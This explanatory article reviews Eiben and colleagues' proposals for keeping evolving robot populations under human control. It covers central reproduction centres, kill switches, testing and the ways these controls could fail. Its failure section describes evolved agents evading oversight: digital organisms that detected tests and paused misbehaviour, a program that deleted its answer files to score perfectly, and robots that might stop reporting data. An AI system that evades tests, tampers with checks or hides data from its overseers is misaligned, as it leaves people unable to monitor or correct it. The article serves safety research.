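# Gusz Eiben and co-authors on controlling and containing evolving robot populations

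## What are evolving robots, and why might people lose control of them?

Evolving robots are physical machines whose designs pass from parents to offspring with some variation. Some designs reproduce more than others, so the population changes over the generations. The idea dates back to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the origin of the word "robot", in which a human character advises robots close to extinction to breed like animals. Towards the end of the twentieth century, computer scientists used selection and inheritance in software, first to solve design and optimisation problems (evolutionary computing) and later to design the bodies and control programs of robots (evolutionary robotics). Nearly all of that evolution has taken place in simulation, where an uncontrolled population can do little harm beyond crashing a computer.

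Machines that evolve in the physical world could do more damage. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) asked how people could stay in control of them. Gusz Eiben is a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who co-wrote a standard textbook on evolutionary computing. His co-authors are the ecologist Jacintha Ellers and the philosophers Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm. Their paper is a conceptual review and reports no new experiments. It draws on biology, robotics and the ethics of technology to work out what could go wrong with machines that hardly existed yet. They granted that the worry may look far-fetched, but argued that people who wait for the problems to appear will most probably start dealing with them too late.

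### From genotype to robot

Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the code it inherits, from its phenotype, the body that results. In robot evolution the genotype is a digital specification of a robot's body and controller, and the phenotype is the physical robot. One round of evolution goes like this:

1. The system scores each robot's behaviour and gives the robots that work well a higher chance of becoming parents.
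2. Software produces a new genotype, either by randomly mixing the genotypes of two parents (recombination) or by making random changes to the genotype of one (mutation).
3. A production facility builds the robot that the new genotype describes.

The first two steps can use methods that evolutionary computing has used for decades. The third is the hard one because no 3D printer can make a complete working robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors. Instead, the printer makes only the body parts, and the other components are kept in a store. Industrial robot arms then collect and assemble the pieces, and the new robot receives its software last. Because each body is expensive, Eiben (2021), in *Real-World Robot Evolution*, also recommends using software to check every new genotype before the third step and reject any that the machinery could not build, or that would produce a robot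 without a battery or without motors.

The EvoSphere is Eiben's design for a habitat where all this could happen. A "birth clinic" produces new robots, which go to a "nursery", where each learns to control its own body and cannot yet reproduce. Robots that pass a test become adults and move to the arena, where they work and may become parents. The others leave the system. Open Access Government's *Robot evolution* (2022), a commercial profile of the Amsterdam group, describes a prototype in which overhead cameras follow the newborn robots while external computers try out one controller after another. An adult in the arena reproduces by sending its genotype to the birth clinic, where software combines it with another robot's. Building every robot in one place is also a safety measure, because closing the birth clinic stops reproduction.

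The nursery is there because random recombination can produce a body and a controller that do not match. For example, a robot may inherit a motor that its controller cannot drive. Learning is also much faster than building. In a rough calculation, Eiben assumes that it takes twelve hours to make a robot, ten seconds to compute and install a new controller, and one minute to test it. One facility would then need about 501 days to make and test 1,000 robots, but less than a day to install and test 1,000 new controllers in an existing robot.

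Designers choose how much of the evolutionary process people run. Eiben sorts evolving systems by whether humans help with reproduction, selection, both or neither. In robot breeding, people supervise evolution, much as they do when breeding cattle. To get a robot for monitoring a rainforest, engineers would build a mock forest, steer a population in it for some generations, stop when a good design appeared and then manufacture copies of it. At the other extreme, Eiben imagines a colony on another planet that makes its parts from local soil and gases and keeps adapting with no direct human oversight. Most of the worries that follow are about systems closer to the colony than to robot breeding.

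### Second-order engineering

An engineer who designs a robot directly decides what its body will look like and how its controller will work. In an interview with Emil Rijcken, Eiben lists what an engineer decides when setting up an evolving population: the genetic language, the mutation and recombination operators, the fitness function that scores the robots, the conditions for reproduction, and the learning method if there is one. These choices shape the robots only indirectly, through many rounds that involve chance. Eiben and colleagues call this second-order engineering, meaning that people build the system that builds the robots. They regard it as the main thing that robot evolution adds to existing debates about AI and robot ethics.

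Evolution would weaken control over robots partly because variation is random, so nobody chooses what the next robot will be. Most variants also fail, so a population has to produce many arbitrary machines to arrive at a few good ones, and each extra machine is another chance of getting a harmful one. In nature, big changes often happen when existing traits are rearranged and take on a new function. The direction and size of such changes are hard to predict, and Eiben and co-authors expect evolving robots to develop capacities that nobody foresaw.

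The point about waste is weaker than it looks, at least for now. Eiben told Rijcken that a system that needs half a day per robot cannot work with a failure rate as high as nature's. Filtering genotypes means fewer failures get built, but the filters he describes catch robots that would not function, not ones that would be dangerous.

*Real Robot Reproduction*, De Carlo's 2025 doctoral thesis, whose supervisors included Eiben, Ellers and Meynen, provides some evidence on unpredictability. De Carlo measured the heritability of robots' traits, roughly how much of the variation in a trait is due to genes, under two kinds of genetic code. A direct code specifies the body part by part, while an indirect code holds rules from which the body develops. Heritability was lower overall with the indirect code, because its genes altered one another's effects more, and evolution moved through the space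 of possible designs in bigger jumps. The unpredictability is therefore partly a design choice. Engineers can use a direct code to make offspring resemble their parents more closely, but they lose some of the more interesting shapes.

### Three kinds of harm

Eiben and colleagues sort the possible harms by the part of the evolutionary process that produces them.

If robots reproduce fast and nothing limits them, they could use up the space, energy and raw materials around them, even if no single robot is dangerous. Eiben and his co-authors call this the multiplication risk and compare it to a locust plague, in which a swarm eats the crops of a vast area and people starve. Elsewhere, Eiben calls it runaway evolution.

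The maladaptation risk comes from selection, which Eiben and his co-authors call "blind" because the designs that do the task best spread, whatever else they do. Robots might take houses apart for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. In the most extreme case, they would hurt people who got in the way of their task. Robots could do all this without malfunctioning if the people who wrote the fitness function forgot to penalise harm such as wrecking a house.

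Eiben and co-authors also describe a risk of domination, in which the harm is a by-product of the robots' abilities and not something they are selected for, even indirectly. Robots might become superior to people intellectually, physically or "emotionally", meaning more stable and consistent. They could then end up arranging human life, perhaps kindly, as a parent who understands a situation better than a child restricts where the child may go and what it may do. People would lose some of their autonomy, even if nobody was physically harmed.

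Eiben and his co-authors think evolving robots could do significant harm without even human-level intelligence. Because the robots have bodies, the intelligence of an animal could be enough. Robots that are individually weak and unintelligent could also cooperate, as ants and wasps do, to achieve things none of them could alone. This sets the concern apart from the more familiar one about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. In 2021, Eiben and his co-authors wrote that many people found superintelligence implausible or too remote to worry about.

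This argument supports the risks of multiplication and maladaptation, but not domination. Eiben and his co-authors describe domination as involving robots that surpass people in some important respect, which in their parent-and-child comparison is understanding the situation better. Someone who finds superintelligence far-fetched can therefore accept the first two risks and still dismiss the third. The argument also doesn't show that harm is likely. It removes one reason for dismissing the possibility, that robots are too stupid, but not the more practical reason that nobody may be able to build robots that reproduce and evolve.

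### How far the hardware has come

The 2021 paper lists six landmarks of robot reproduction or evolution in the real world, and is candid about their limits.

| Year | System | What it demonstrated | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | GOLEM | Bodies and controllers evolved together in simulation, and researchers then built the result | Evolution in hardware; sensors |
| 2005 | Molecubes | Robots made of cubes constructed replicas of themselves | A genotype, and so any variation: every copy was identical |
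| 2012 | Tadro | Researchers built and tested successive generations of swimming robots to study early vertebrates | Sensors; more than one physical robot at a time |
| 2015 | Cambridge system | A partly automated process built modular robots from genotypes, generation after generation | Sensors; more than one physical robot at a time |
| 2016 | Robot Baby Project | Robots with genotypes produced offspring that joined them in the same environment | Sensors |
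| 2019 | Autonomous Robot Evolution | A facility built robots with sensors from genotypes, hands-free | A complete evolutionary cycle, as of 2021 |

The Cambridge system carried out evolution in hardware, in a narrow sense. A robot arm stacked and glued a few cubic modules, and the distance the finished robot crawled determined whether its genotype was passed on. But an external computer drove the robots, and in some of the experiments people had to help build them. In the Robot Baby Project, described by Jelisavcic, de Carlo and colleagues in *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (2017), two robots learned to walk, and the researchers then combined their genotypes and assembled one child by hand. VU Amsterdam, in *Are the robots taking over?*, describes the birth as a world first. The project showed that the stages of the life cycle fit together, but a single birth is not evolution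 because evolution needs selection over generations.

In July 2021, Eiben wrote that a working system combining a birth clinic, nursery and arena was five to ten years away. That November, he and his colleagues forecast that the first robots to reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously would probably arrive within a decade. In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, a chapter in a book about Čapek's play, Nitschke and Eiben wrote that as of 2022 real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. They named 3D printing as the main obstacle.

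The most serious attempt since then is the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which universities in Britain and the Netherlands launched in 2018. After its first year, Eiben told Communications of the ACM that the team wanted to have a system by the end of four years that would produce generation after generation of complex robots in the real world. He told Rijcken more frankly that "typical for such visionary projects is that we will not make it."

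By 2024, the team had combined evolution in simulation with tests of physical robots. In each round, ten simulated populations produced 500 designs in total, and the team chose five to build and test in an arena about two metres across. The four that ranked highest then seeded the next round of simulation. Four rounds produced 20 physical robots. Printing one body took about four hours on average, and the team expected the facility to make roughly ten robots a week. Its robot arm worked without a camera, so a person had to stay nearby to deal with parts that it failed to grip. The process was still too slow and too dependent on people for the robots to multiply like locusts.

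Whether that fulfils the forecast depends on how strictly we interpret "semi-autonomously". On a generous interpretation, the prediction has come true early, because the robots had genotypes, their measured performance influenced the next generation, and a machine did most of the assembly. But most of the variation and selection happened inside a computer, and the robots could not have produced another generation without the staff. A population would have to be much more independent than this to escape human control.

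Work from 2025 and 2026 has advanced the design of robots much more than their reproduction. Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, built legged machines out of modules that are each a complete robot, so the machines can keep moving after damage that would disable an ordinary legged robot. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Evolved Robots Are Born to Run and Refuse to Die* (2026), an evolutionary process helped to design these "metamachines", which run outdoors and can combine into new configurations. Hale (2026), in *These Robots "Evolved" In An AI Simulation*, quotes one of the researchers calling them the first robots to go outdoors after evolving in a computer. Although the metamachines can recombine, they do not make new modules.

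In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further by evolving grippers without assuming fingers or a palm. A genotype describes up to five appendages growing from a central piece, and each candidate learns its task in simulation before it receives a score. Software then turns the winning designs into blueprints for printing and assembly. One evolved gripper with two working appendages rotated unfamiliar objects at an average of 1.39 radians per second, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier design of this kind. Another picked up unfamiliar objects in about eight out of ten attempts. These are large gains, but as in GOLEM a quarter of a century earlier, the robots evolve in simulation and are built afterwards.

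Work on machines that copy themselves has also continued. *Robotic Budding* (2026) is about physical self-reproduction that starts from identical cells and produces bodies of different shapes, whereas the Molecubes could make only replicas. Different shapes would remove one of the limits in the table. For such machines to evolve, the differences would also have to be heritable and affect which robots reproduce.

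The forecast's decade ends in 2031. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a population of physical robots that reproduces and evolves over many generations without people doing part of the work. Researchers use simulation to save the time it takes to build robots, but in 2025 De Carlo still found the differences between simulated and real environments large and very difficult to overcome.

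## How would a central reproduction facility keep people in charge?

People control robot reproduction today because robots cannot reproduce without them. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues want robots to stay dependent on people even when the technology no longer requires it. In 2021 they proposed that new robots should be made only at one or a few reproduction centres. These facilities would have 3D printers and automated assembly, and people could shut them down. Robots "in the wild" could still find mates and combine their genotypes, but they could not build their offspring's bodies themselves.

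### From genotype to release

Combined, the safeguards in the 2021 proposal would work like this:

1. Software creates a genotype from one or two parents. At this point the new robot is only a file.
2. Inspectors examine the genotype and destroy it if it fails a safety test.
3. If the genotype passes and there is room in the day's quota, machines at the centre build the robot.
4. Staff test the finished robot before they release it.
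5. Staff log the birth with the robot's genotype and parents, so they know how many robots there are and how they are related.

At any time, the people in charge can use a kill switch, which shuts down production and so halts evolution.

In 2019, Alex Ellery and Eiben described the same arrangement in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, in which genotypes recombine freely but only one production centre can turn them into robots. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is developing self-replicating machines for the Moon. Controlling the building stage makes sense because a genotype is easy to copy and send, while a robot needs motors, a battery and something to assemble them.

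An inspector could learn more from a genotype if the genetic code is direct than if it is indirect. In 2013, Eiben, Bredeche and colleagues pointed out in *The Triangle of Life* that with an indirect code the same genotype can lead to different shapes, depending on circumstances and chance. A centre that prints its robots could get around this by having software turn the genotype into a blueprint for people to inspect. But even a complete blueprint would not show how the robot will behave, because the robot still has to learn to control its body.

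A lot therefore depends on testing the finished robot. Ordinary factories can test a few samples because they aim to make identical copies, but robots from a reproduction centre differ from one another, so staff would have to test each one. The nursery already ends with a test. Geluk (2017), in *Robotbaby trapt de industriële evolutie af*, a Dutch magazine interview, reports that Eiben wants people to use such an "exam" to decide whether a robot may have offspring. In principle, a robot could be good enough to use but not be allowed to pass on its design. Eiben does not explain what the exam would cover, and a robot that does well in a protected environment may still do harm in a situation the examiners did not foresee.

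### The kill switch and the freeze switch

Eiben's original kill switch was more drastic. In *Evolution of Things* (2011), Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues discussed physical evolution in general, in bacteria as well as robots, and warned that it could run away and might also produce new, unwanted features. Researchers could reduce the risk by working in secure, isolated environments, as they do with dangerous germs. But isolation would defeat the purpose of robot companions, waste-eating organisms or medical nano-robots, which have to live among people or inside them. For these, Eiben and his colleagues called for a "kill switch" that would let human supervisors shut down the whole system, but they did not explain how it would work.

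The same paper also proposes a "freeze switch", which would let people stop further evolution without killing the system once they recognised that the evolving objects had the properties they wanted.

The kill switch in the 2021 proposal acts more like this freeze switch, because it stops births but leaves existing robots running. Eiben told Rijcken that the robots "may not drop down 'dead' immediately", but at least they would not reproduce any more. This is fine if people are stopping evolution because they have a good design, but it is a weakness if something has gone wrong.

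The weakness is more serious for some problems than for others. If there are too many robots, closing the centre stops the growth, and the population will shrink as robots wear out. If robots are cutting up car tyres, closing the centre stops more robots like them from being born, but the ones already at large can carry on until they break down. That could take a long time if they can repair themselves, and in 2013 Eiben and colleagues regarded self-repair as an essential feature of evolving robots.

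The surviving robots might also keep changing. Eiben told Geluk that robots should go on learning as adults, and that they could send one another the contents of their "brains" by wifi and combine them with their own. The 2011 paper describes systems in which controllers evolve entirely on the robots' own processors, with new controllers replacing old ones in the same body. Closing a reproduction centre would stop bodies from evolving but would not stop these processes, so the robots' behaviour might continue to evolve.

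Eiben also told Geluk that people must be able to switch off the robots themselves, partly because robots that learn separately may judge the same situation differently. An off switch would deal with robots already at large, but it is a separate control that a reproduction centre does not provide.

### Why Eiben rejected eggs and pregnancy

In 2013, Eiben was still considering other ways for robots to reproduce. *The Triangle of Life* lists three feasible options for robots made of modules. Parents could send a new genotype to a central birth clinic, Eiben's usual name for the reproduction centre. One parent could take itself apart so that its modules could form the child. Or spare modules could act as eggs, each collecting genotypes from robots, selecting two, combining and mutating them, and then recruiting other modules to form the new body. Researchers had already used a simple simulation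 of the egg system to study how the lifetimes of eggs and robots affected the size and stability of the population. Unlike a birth clinic, the egg system has no single place where people can stop all births.

By 2017, Eiben had come to oppose letting robots lay eggs. He told Geluk that robots that laid eggs or became pregnant in the wild would be impossible to control and therefore too dangerous. He said his team had chosen a single birth clinic on ethical grounds. He accepted that there might one day be more than one location, but said that robots should never be able to build or alter birth clinics.

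Eiben has since repeated the argument at least twice. In the interview with Rijcken, which is undated but mentions a 2018 grant and so is from that year or later, he also rejects a robot equivalent of cell division and insists on building only systems with a central production unit. Nitschke and Eiben write that nobody should set up a physically evolving robot system without an emergency switch. A production centre is a single point of failure for the robots, they write, and "for us humans this is the kill switch." They are slightly less strict than Eiben is in the interview, because they accept that there may be other ways to guarantee safety and recommend being wary of distributed reproduction.

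Their chapter describes the state of the technology as of 2022, and its page proofs are from May 2023. Čejková (2025), who edited the book, writes in *End-of-Year Balances* that MIT Press published the book in January 2024. The chapter is therefore better evidence of what Eiben thought soon after the 2021 paper than of a later change of mind.

Emma Hart, a computer scientist at Edinburgh Napier University, has also backed the idea. In 2022, ZME Science quoted her as calling a central reproduction system with a human overseer and a kill switch the "most obvious and effective solution". She is Eiben's colleague on the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, so she is not an independent judge of his proposal.

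### What a limit on births would achieve

Ellery and Eiben use a short formula to show how fast machines could multiply without a reproduction centre:

$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1+r)^i$$

Here *r* is the number of offspring each machine produces per generation and *m* is the number of generations. For a proposed system on the Moon, they set *r* to 2 and *m* to 13 and get about two million machines. The exact sum is 3 + 9 + 27 + … + 3<sup>13</sup> = 2,391,483.

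This sum is more than the number of machines that would exist at the end, because it adds up the population in all thirteen generations and so counts surviving machines repeatedly. If every machine survives and makes two more in each generation, the population triples each time, and one machine becomes 3<sup>13</sup> = 1,594,323.

The result also depends on old machines continuing to reproduce. If each machine made two offspring and then stopped, there would be 16,383 machines after thirteen generations, including the original. That is still exponential growth, but the total is about a hundred times smaller.

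For comparison, a reproduction centre limited to ten robots a day could make at most 3,650 a year, no matter how many robots were ready to become parents. The limit of ten is only an illustration, since the 2021 paper proposes a daily limit but gives no figure. Ten would be generous by current standards. Hart put the time to print and assemble one robot at about four hours, so a single production line running around the clock could make at most six a day.

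The table assumes that the self-replicating population starts with one machine and produces a new generation every month, that the centre starts with no machines, and that nothing breaks.

| Time | Self-replicating machines | Robots from a centre making ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27 | about 900 |
| 6 months | 729 | about 1,800 |
| 7 months | 2,187 | about 2,100 |
| 10 months | 59,049 | about 3,000 |
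| 13 months | 1,594,323 | about 4,000 |

For the first six months, there are fewer self-replicating machines than robots from the centre. People who planned to step in once there were too many might see no reason to do so then, and seven months later there would be more than a million. A fixed limit on daily production does not depend on anyone noticing the problem in time. It also means the population levels off if robots wear out. If each robot lasted two years, a centre making ten a day could never sustain more than about 7,300.

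All of this assumes that robots cannot build more reproduction centres. If they could, the number of centres could grow exponentially, and the daily limit at each one would not help much. This is why it matters that Eiben wants to prevent robots from building or altering birth clinics.

Fast growth was the whole appeal of Ellery's machines on the Moon, so Ellery and Eiben concluded that full centralisation was not practical there and relied on other layers of protection. Eiben supports central production more firmly for evolving robots on Earth than for self-replicating machines in space.

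### Robot breeding

A limit on births means choosing between genotypes, because there will be more of them than the centre can build. According to ZME Science, Hart's team can test digital versions of new robots in a simulator within seconds and prioritise the promising ones for production. Whoever sets the priorities has some control over selection as well as reproduction.

Robot breeding gives people much more of that control. Eiben told Rijcken that farmers have controlled selection for thousands of years but could not interfere directly with reproduction until genetic engineering. Robot breeders could control both from the start, because people write the rules for recombination and mutation and run the facility that makes the robots. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly use "breeder" for scenarios where people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction.

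A reproduction centre can also operate without a breeder. Nitschke and Eiben write that the robots themselves, a program or a human breeder can choose the mates. Eiben told Rijcken that he had begun to study robots that choose mates by their appearance instead of how well they work. He had in mind the peacock, whose tail attracts mates but also makes the bird easier to catch and increases the amount of food it needs. Robots might likewise evolve useless or even dangerous features, even if every robot came from an approved centre and the daily limit was never exceeded. Inspectors could reject the worst robots, but they would be working against the robots' own choices, whereas a breeder can change the direction in which the population evolves.

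Maladaptation is still a risk with breeding. A breeder who looks only at how fast robots do their job may favour harmful robots, as a badly written fitness function would. But the breeder sees each generation and can change the criteria before the next. Breeding may be the first kind of robot evolution that people have to regulate. Eiben thought robot breeding farms could exist within five years with enough funding, whereas unsupervised evolution in space would take another ten or fifteen.

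### Predicting the robots and shaping their goals

The 2021 proposal includes two measures to support the reproduction centre, both of which borrow from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence.

One approach is to build models that predict how the population will evolve, so that people can intervene before a harmful trait spreads. Robots are easier to monitor than animals because researchers can record what they sense, do and send one another, as well as what goes on inside their controllers. Eiben told Rijcken that people could use such data in a system for controlling the robots while they operate.

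Eiben and his co-authors admit that they can't yet predict how robots would evolve in the real world. Doing so would take a lot of data and computing power, and there may also be fundamental limits to predicting what emerges when evolving robots interact in a changing environment that nobody fully knows. But they point out that forecasts of the weather and of epidemics are useful without being accurate in every detail.

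The comparison works better for some risks than for others. Epidemic models estimate how far a known disease will spread, and a similar model could estimate how many robots there will be, but a centre with a daily limit already controls that number. People would most need a warning about behaviour that no robot has shown before, such as taking a house apart for its stones. A model may not include such behaviour.

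The other measure is value loading, which means giving robots goals that are safe for people. For example, designers could make robots that do not want to reproduce independently and so would not "revolt" against the reproduction centre. If this worked, people would not have to rely entirely on physical barriers.

The robots' features change from one generation to the next, and their goals could change too, so Eiben and his co-authors call it risky to rely on the features that individual robots have now. They want staff to screen newborn robots and verify that the intended values are still there. They say this needs new technology to keep the values fixed while letting the rest of the robot evolve. Eiben told Rijcken that the general problem was how to limit evolution without disabling it, and that he had no answer.

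People also disagree about which values to give robots. Eiben pointed out to Geluk that countries have different views on this, and asked who would decide. The example of a robot that doesn't want to reproduce independently partly avoids the problem, because people with very different values could agree on it. They would find it much harder to agree on how a robot should weigh its task against, say, somebody's property or privacy.

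### Who would be responsible?

Someone has to decide when to use the kill switch, and someone has to answer for the robots if they do harm. Robot evolution makes it hard to say who, because people shape the robots only indirectly. Eiben and his co-authors think it is unclear how far the designers are responsible for effects several generations later.

They describe this as a possible responsibility gap, in which someone should take responsibility for a significant risk of harm but there is no obvious person to do it. The gap concerns whom to blame afterwards, and also who should monitor the robots and take precautions beforehand, because a kill switch is of little use if nobody has the job of deciding when to press it.

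Their solution is meaningful human control, which can be indirect. Nobody has to steer each robot as a driver steers a car, provided that people shape the process and it is possible to say who is responsible. They rely on a 2018 account by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which they summarise as two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system behaves in line with human values and interests.
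- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace the system's behaviour back to at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally and socially.

Eiben and his co-authors add that people should be able to monitor what is happening, the way they can track a parcel.

Eiben and his co-authors think that their measures meet the tracking condition to a significant extent. Staff at the centre could see how many robots it was making and of what types, and prediction models would show where evolution was heading. If the robots were no longer serving human interests, people could use the kill switch. Their assessment seems too generous, because they also say that the prediction models are beyond reach. Without them, staff might discover harmful behaviour only after releasing the robots, and the kill switch would not improve those robots' behaviour. The argument is stronger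 for robot breeding, where people's preferences influence every generation.

Eiben and his co-authors do not think they have met the tracing condition, because nobody yet understands or controls the evolutionary process well enough. With a log of every genotype and a complete family tree, investigators could find out which parents and mutations had led to a dangerous robot, but tracing requires a person who understands the process. A manager who approves genotypes without being able to tell what they will lead to does not qualify, even if legally liable.

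Eiben and his co-authors hope that research on evolving robots will improve the scientific understanding of evolution, which could help people understand these populations well enough to have meaningful control. In that case, researchers would have to run evolving populations before they had that understanding. That is easier to defend on a breeding farm, where people can examine every robot and stop after any generation, than in a colony on another planet.

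## How could these controls fail, and what would they cost?

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues warn that evolving robots could adapt their behaviour to escape the controls, and that people would have to keep adjusting the controls to stay ahead. They compare this to a co-evolutionary arms race, as when faster prey leads to faster predators, which leads to faster prey. Cars, by contrast, do not change from one batch to the next unless somebody redesigns them, so a safety check that works this year will probably work next year.

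Robots could get past a control without wanting to escape. If some of them inherit a trait that gets them past it, and getting past it means more offspring, the trait will spread. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, describes a case where creatures got around one scoring rule and then its replacement. A researcher named Krcah wanted creatures that could jump, and scored them on how high their centre of gravity got. Some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how far each creature's lowest block got from the ground, and evolution produced tall poles that didn't jump either. They toppled head first and swung their feet into the air, and some scored nearly ten times better.

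People would have two advantages in an arms race with robots. A robot takes hours to build, whereas an engineer may be able to change a rule in minutes. People can also end the race by closing the reproduction centre. Neither advantage helps much unless someone notices that the robots have got past a control.

### How robots might escape

The most obvious failure is that robots find a way to reproduce outside the centre. Eiben and his co-authors call this the "Jurassic Park scenario" and think it very unlikely. As a precaution, they suggest making robots depend on an ingredient whose supply people control, much as biologists make engineered microbes depend on a particular nutrient. At present almost any advanced component would do, because robots cannot make their own processors or motors. But Eiben and his co-authors expect 3D printers to make such parts eventually, and people would then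 have to find something else that robots need and can't get.

Eiben and his co-authors consider it more realistic that robots would stop sharing data about what they do. This could evolve if people used the data to remove badly behaved robots, because robots that withheld data would survive. They propose a mandatory recorder in every robot, like the flight recorder in an aircraft, which they say would solve part of the problem. But a flight recorder mostly helps investigators after a crash. The centre could also refuse to build offspring for any robot that had stopped reporting, so that withholding data would no longer be an evolutionary advantage.

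The records would have to be stored where the robots could not alter them. In an experiment on software that evolves repairs for faulty programs, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

Safe goals could also drift over the generations, hence the screening of every newborn robot.

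People's feelings could also make the controls fail. Robots might evolve big eyes, appealing movements or "lovely" sounds, and people might then give them extra energy or let them reproduce. People might also be unwilling to switch off a robot they liked, or to use the kill switch on the whole population. Eiben and his co-authors think humans are vulnerable to this because our emotions evolved for dealing with other people and familiar animals.

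This seems more likely than reproduction in the wild because it can happen gradually. A robot that is slightly more appealing than the others may get slightly more energy, but a robot that can do only a small part of a factory's work still can't build a child.

The 2021 paper doesn't offer a way to deal with people becoming fond of the robots. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (Bryson, 2016) describes British principles from 2011 under which robots should not have a deceptive appearance and owners should be able to find out how their robots work. A manufacturer can follow the rule about appearance by not giving a robot big eyes. If big eyes evolve, an inspector has to notice them and reject a robot that people like. It would probably help if the people who worked with the robots had no say in which ones reproduced.

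### How good would the tests have to be?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a centre makes ten robots a day, or 3,650 a year. If 1% of them are dangerous and the test catches 99% of those, then

$$3{,}650 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.365$$

dangerous robots get through each year, or about one every three years. With a test that catches 90%, it would be three or four a year. One every three years might be acceptable if the danger is to car tyres, but not if it is to people's lives.

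Better tests would probably take longer and so require more space. The centre would need room for ten robots at a time if each spent a day under observation, and for about 300 if each spent a month. Staff would also reject some harmless robots by mistake. If they rejected 1% of the safe ones, about half of all the robots they rejected would be safe.

The calculation treats each failure of the test as independent of the others. This is reasonable for cars, which don't reproduce. But a dangerous robot that passes the test may reproduce, and its offspring may inherit whatever let it pass. Suppose that a dangerous design always passes and also does its task better, so that each robot with the design leaves an average of 1.2 offspring that share it, while the average across all robots is one. One such robot would then have an average of about 95 descendants with the design in the twenty-fifth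 generation. The test would still catch 99% of the kinds of danger it caught at the start, but most of the danger would now come from the design it misses.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria ran into this problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise. Every test used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying until the test was over.

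He then made the test inputs random, like those in the normal environment, so that the organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Certain tasks sped up an organism's copying, and some organisms now did these tasks only part of the time. An organism that did them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. He finally stopped the rise by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors.

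For robots, the equivalent would be monitoring them after release and switching off individuals that misbehave. A reproduction centre could do only the family tree part of this. The recorder and a separate off switch therefore matter more than they appear to in the 2021 proposal, where screening happens before release.

Robots that evolve in hardware reproduce far more slowly than small programs, so they would have far fewer chances to evolve a way around a test. But current projects evolve many designs in simulation for each robot they build. If a simulated safety test decides which designs survive, a population could go through many generations of selection for passing it before anyone builds a robot. It would be safer to keep some tests out of the simulation and use them only on finished robots.

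### Layers of protection on the Moon

In their 2019 paper, Ellery and Eiben did not trust any single control for their self-replicating machines on the Moon. They took as their model the layered air defences that the Royal Navy adopted after the Falklands war. Besides central production, they considered these layers:

- **Salt from Earth.** Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, and without them the machines could not make certain magnets, sensors, plastics and oils. People on Earth could stop sending salt.
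- **Metals from one place on the Moon.** Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium would come from asteroid material at the lunar south pole. Without these, there would be no motors or tool steel.
- **Fixed neural weights.** Engineers would train the machines' neural networks in advance, and the machines could not go on learning.
- **No transmission between machines.** They could receive messages but not send them to one another, so they could not pool their computing power.
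- **Error-correcting codes.** Each machine would check its genetic instructions for copying errors and repair them, to suppress mutation.

The simplest way to correct errors is to keep three copies of the instructions and take a majority vote on every bit. If each copy of a bit is wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the vote goes wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 \approx 3p^2.$$

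Ellery and Eiben give a typical error rate for spacecraft communications of one bit in a million. Voting would reduce that to about three in a trillion. They consider plain repetition inefficient and recommend combining it with several layers of more compact codes. Engineers can make errors as rare as they like this way, if they have enough memory.

Some layers have drawbacks. The machines' analogue circuits would all differ slightly, so each network might need fine-tuning after manufacture, which is hard with fixed weights. Ellery and Eiben call this a quandary. A machine that can't transmit would need a separate channel to send people the operational data that the 2021 paper relies on. The machines would recycle some of their salt, so a salt embargo might not take effect until their stocks ran low.

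Error-correcting codes protect only the instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, quotes C. Phoenix on "physical mutation", in which a badly built robot arm builds other arms with the same fault even though the blueprint has not changed. This matters less at a reproduction centre, because robots do not build their own children. A faulty arm at the centre could affect every robot it assembled, but staff could repair it.

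*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) considers interstellar probes, which have no supplies to cut off, so only the error-correcting codes from the earlier scheme would still work. Ellery proposes adding a counter modelled on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes that get shorter when cells divide. Each machine would carry a row of blank memory cells, physically remove one before making a copy, and stop reproducing when none were left. But machines that make two offspring per generation need a second counter, and if that one breaks they could multiply without limit, which Ellery compares to cancer. The counters also have to work in every machine, while a reproduction centre has to work in only one place.

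### Why centralise robots on Earth but not on the Moon?

Ellery and Eiben list central production as their first safeguard, but by the end of the paper they abandon it as impractical because it would prevent the machines' fast growth. Even central depots for salt and metal become bottlenecks as the number of machines grows. Two years later, Eiben and his new co-authors also put central reproduction first, but they did not abandon it.

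Ellery and Eiben compare populations of machines in a table that helps reconcile the two positions. The version here places their lunar machines where the safeguards would put them.

| | Production in one centre | Machines reproduce anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical copies** | Ordinary factory | Self-replicating machines on the Moon |
| **Offspring vary** | EvoSphere | Evolving self-replicators |

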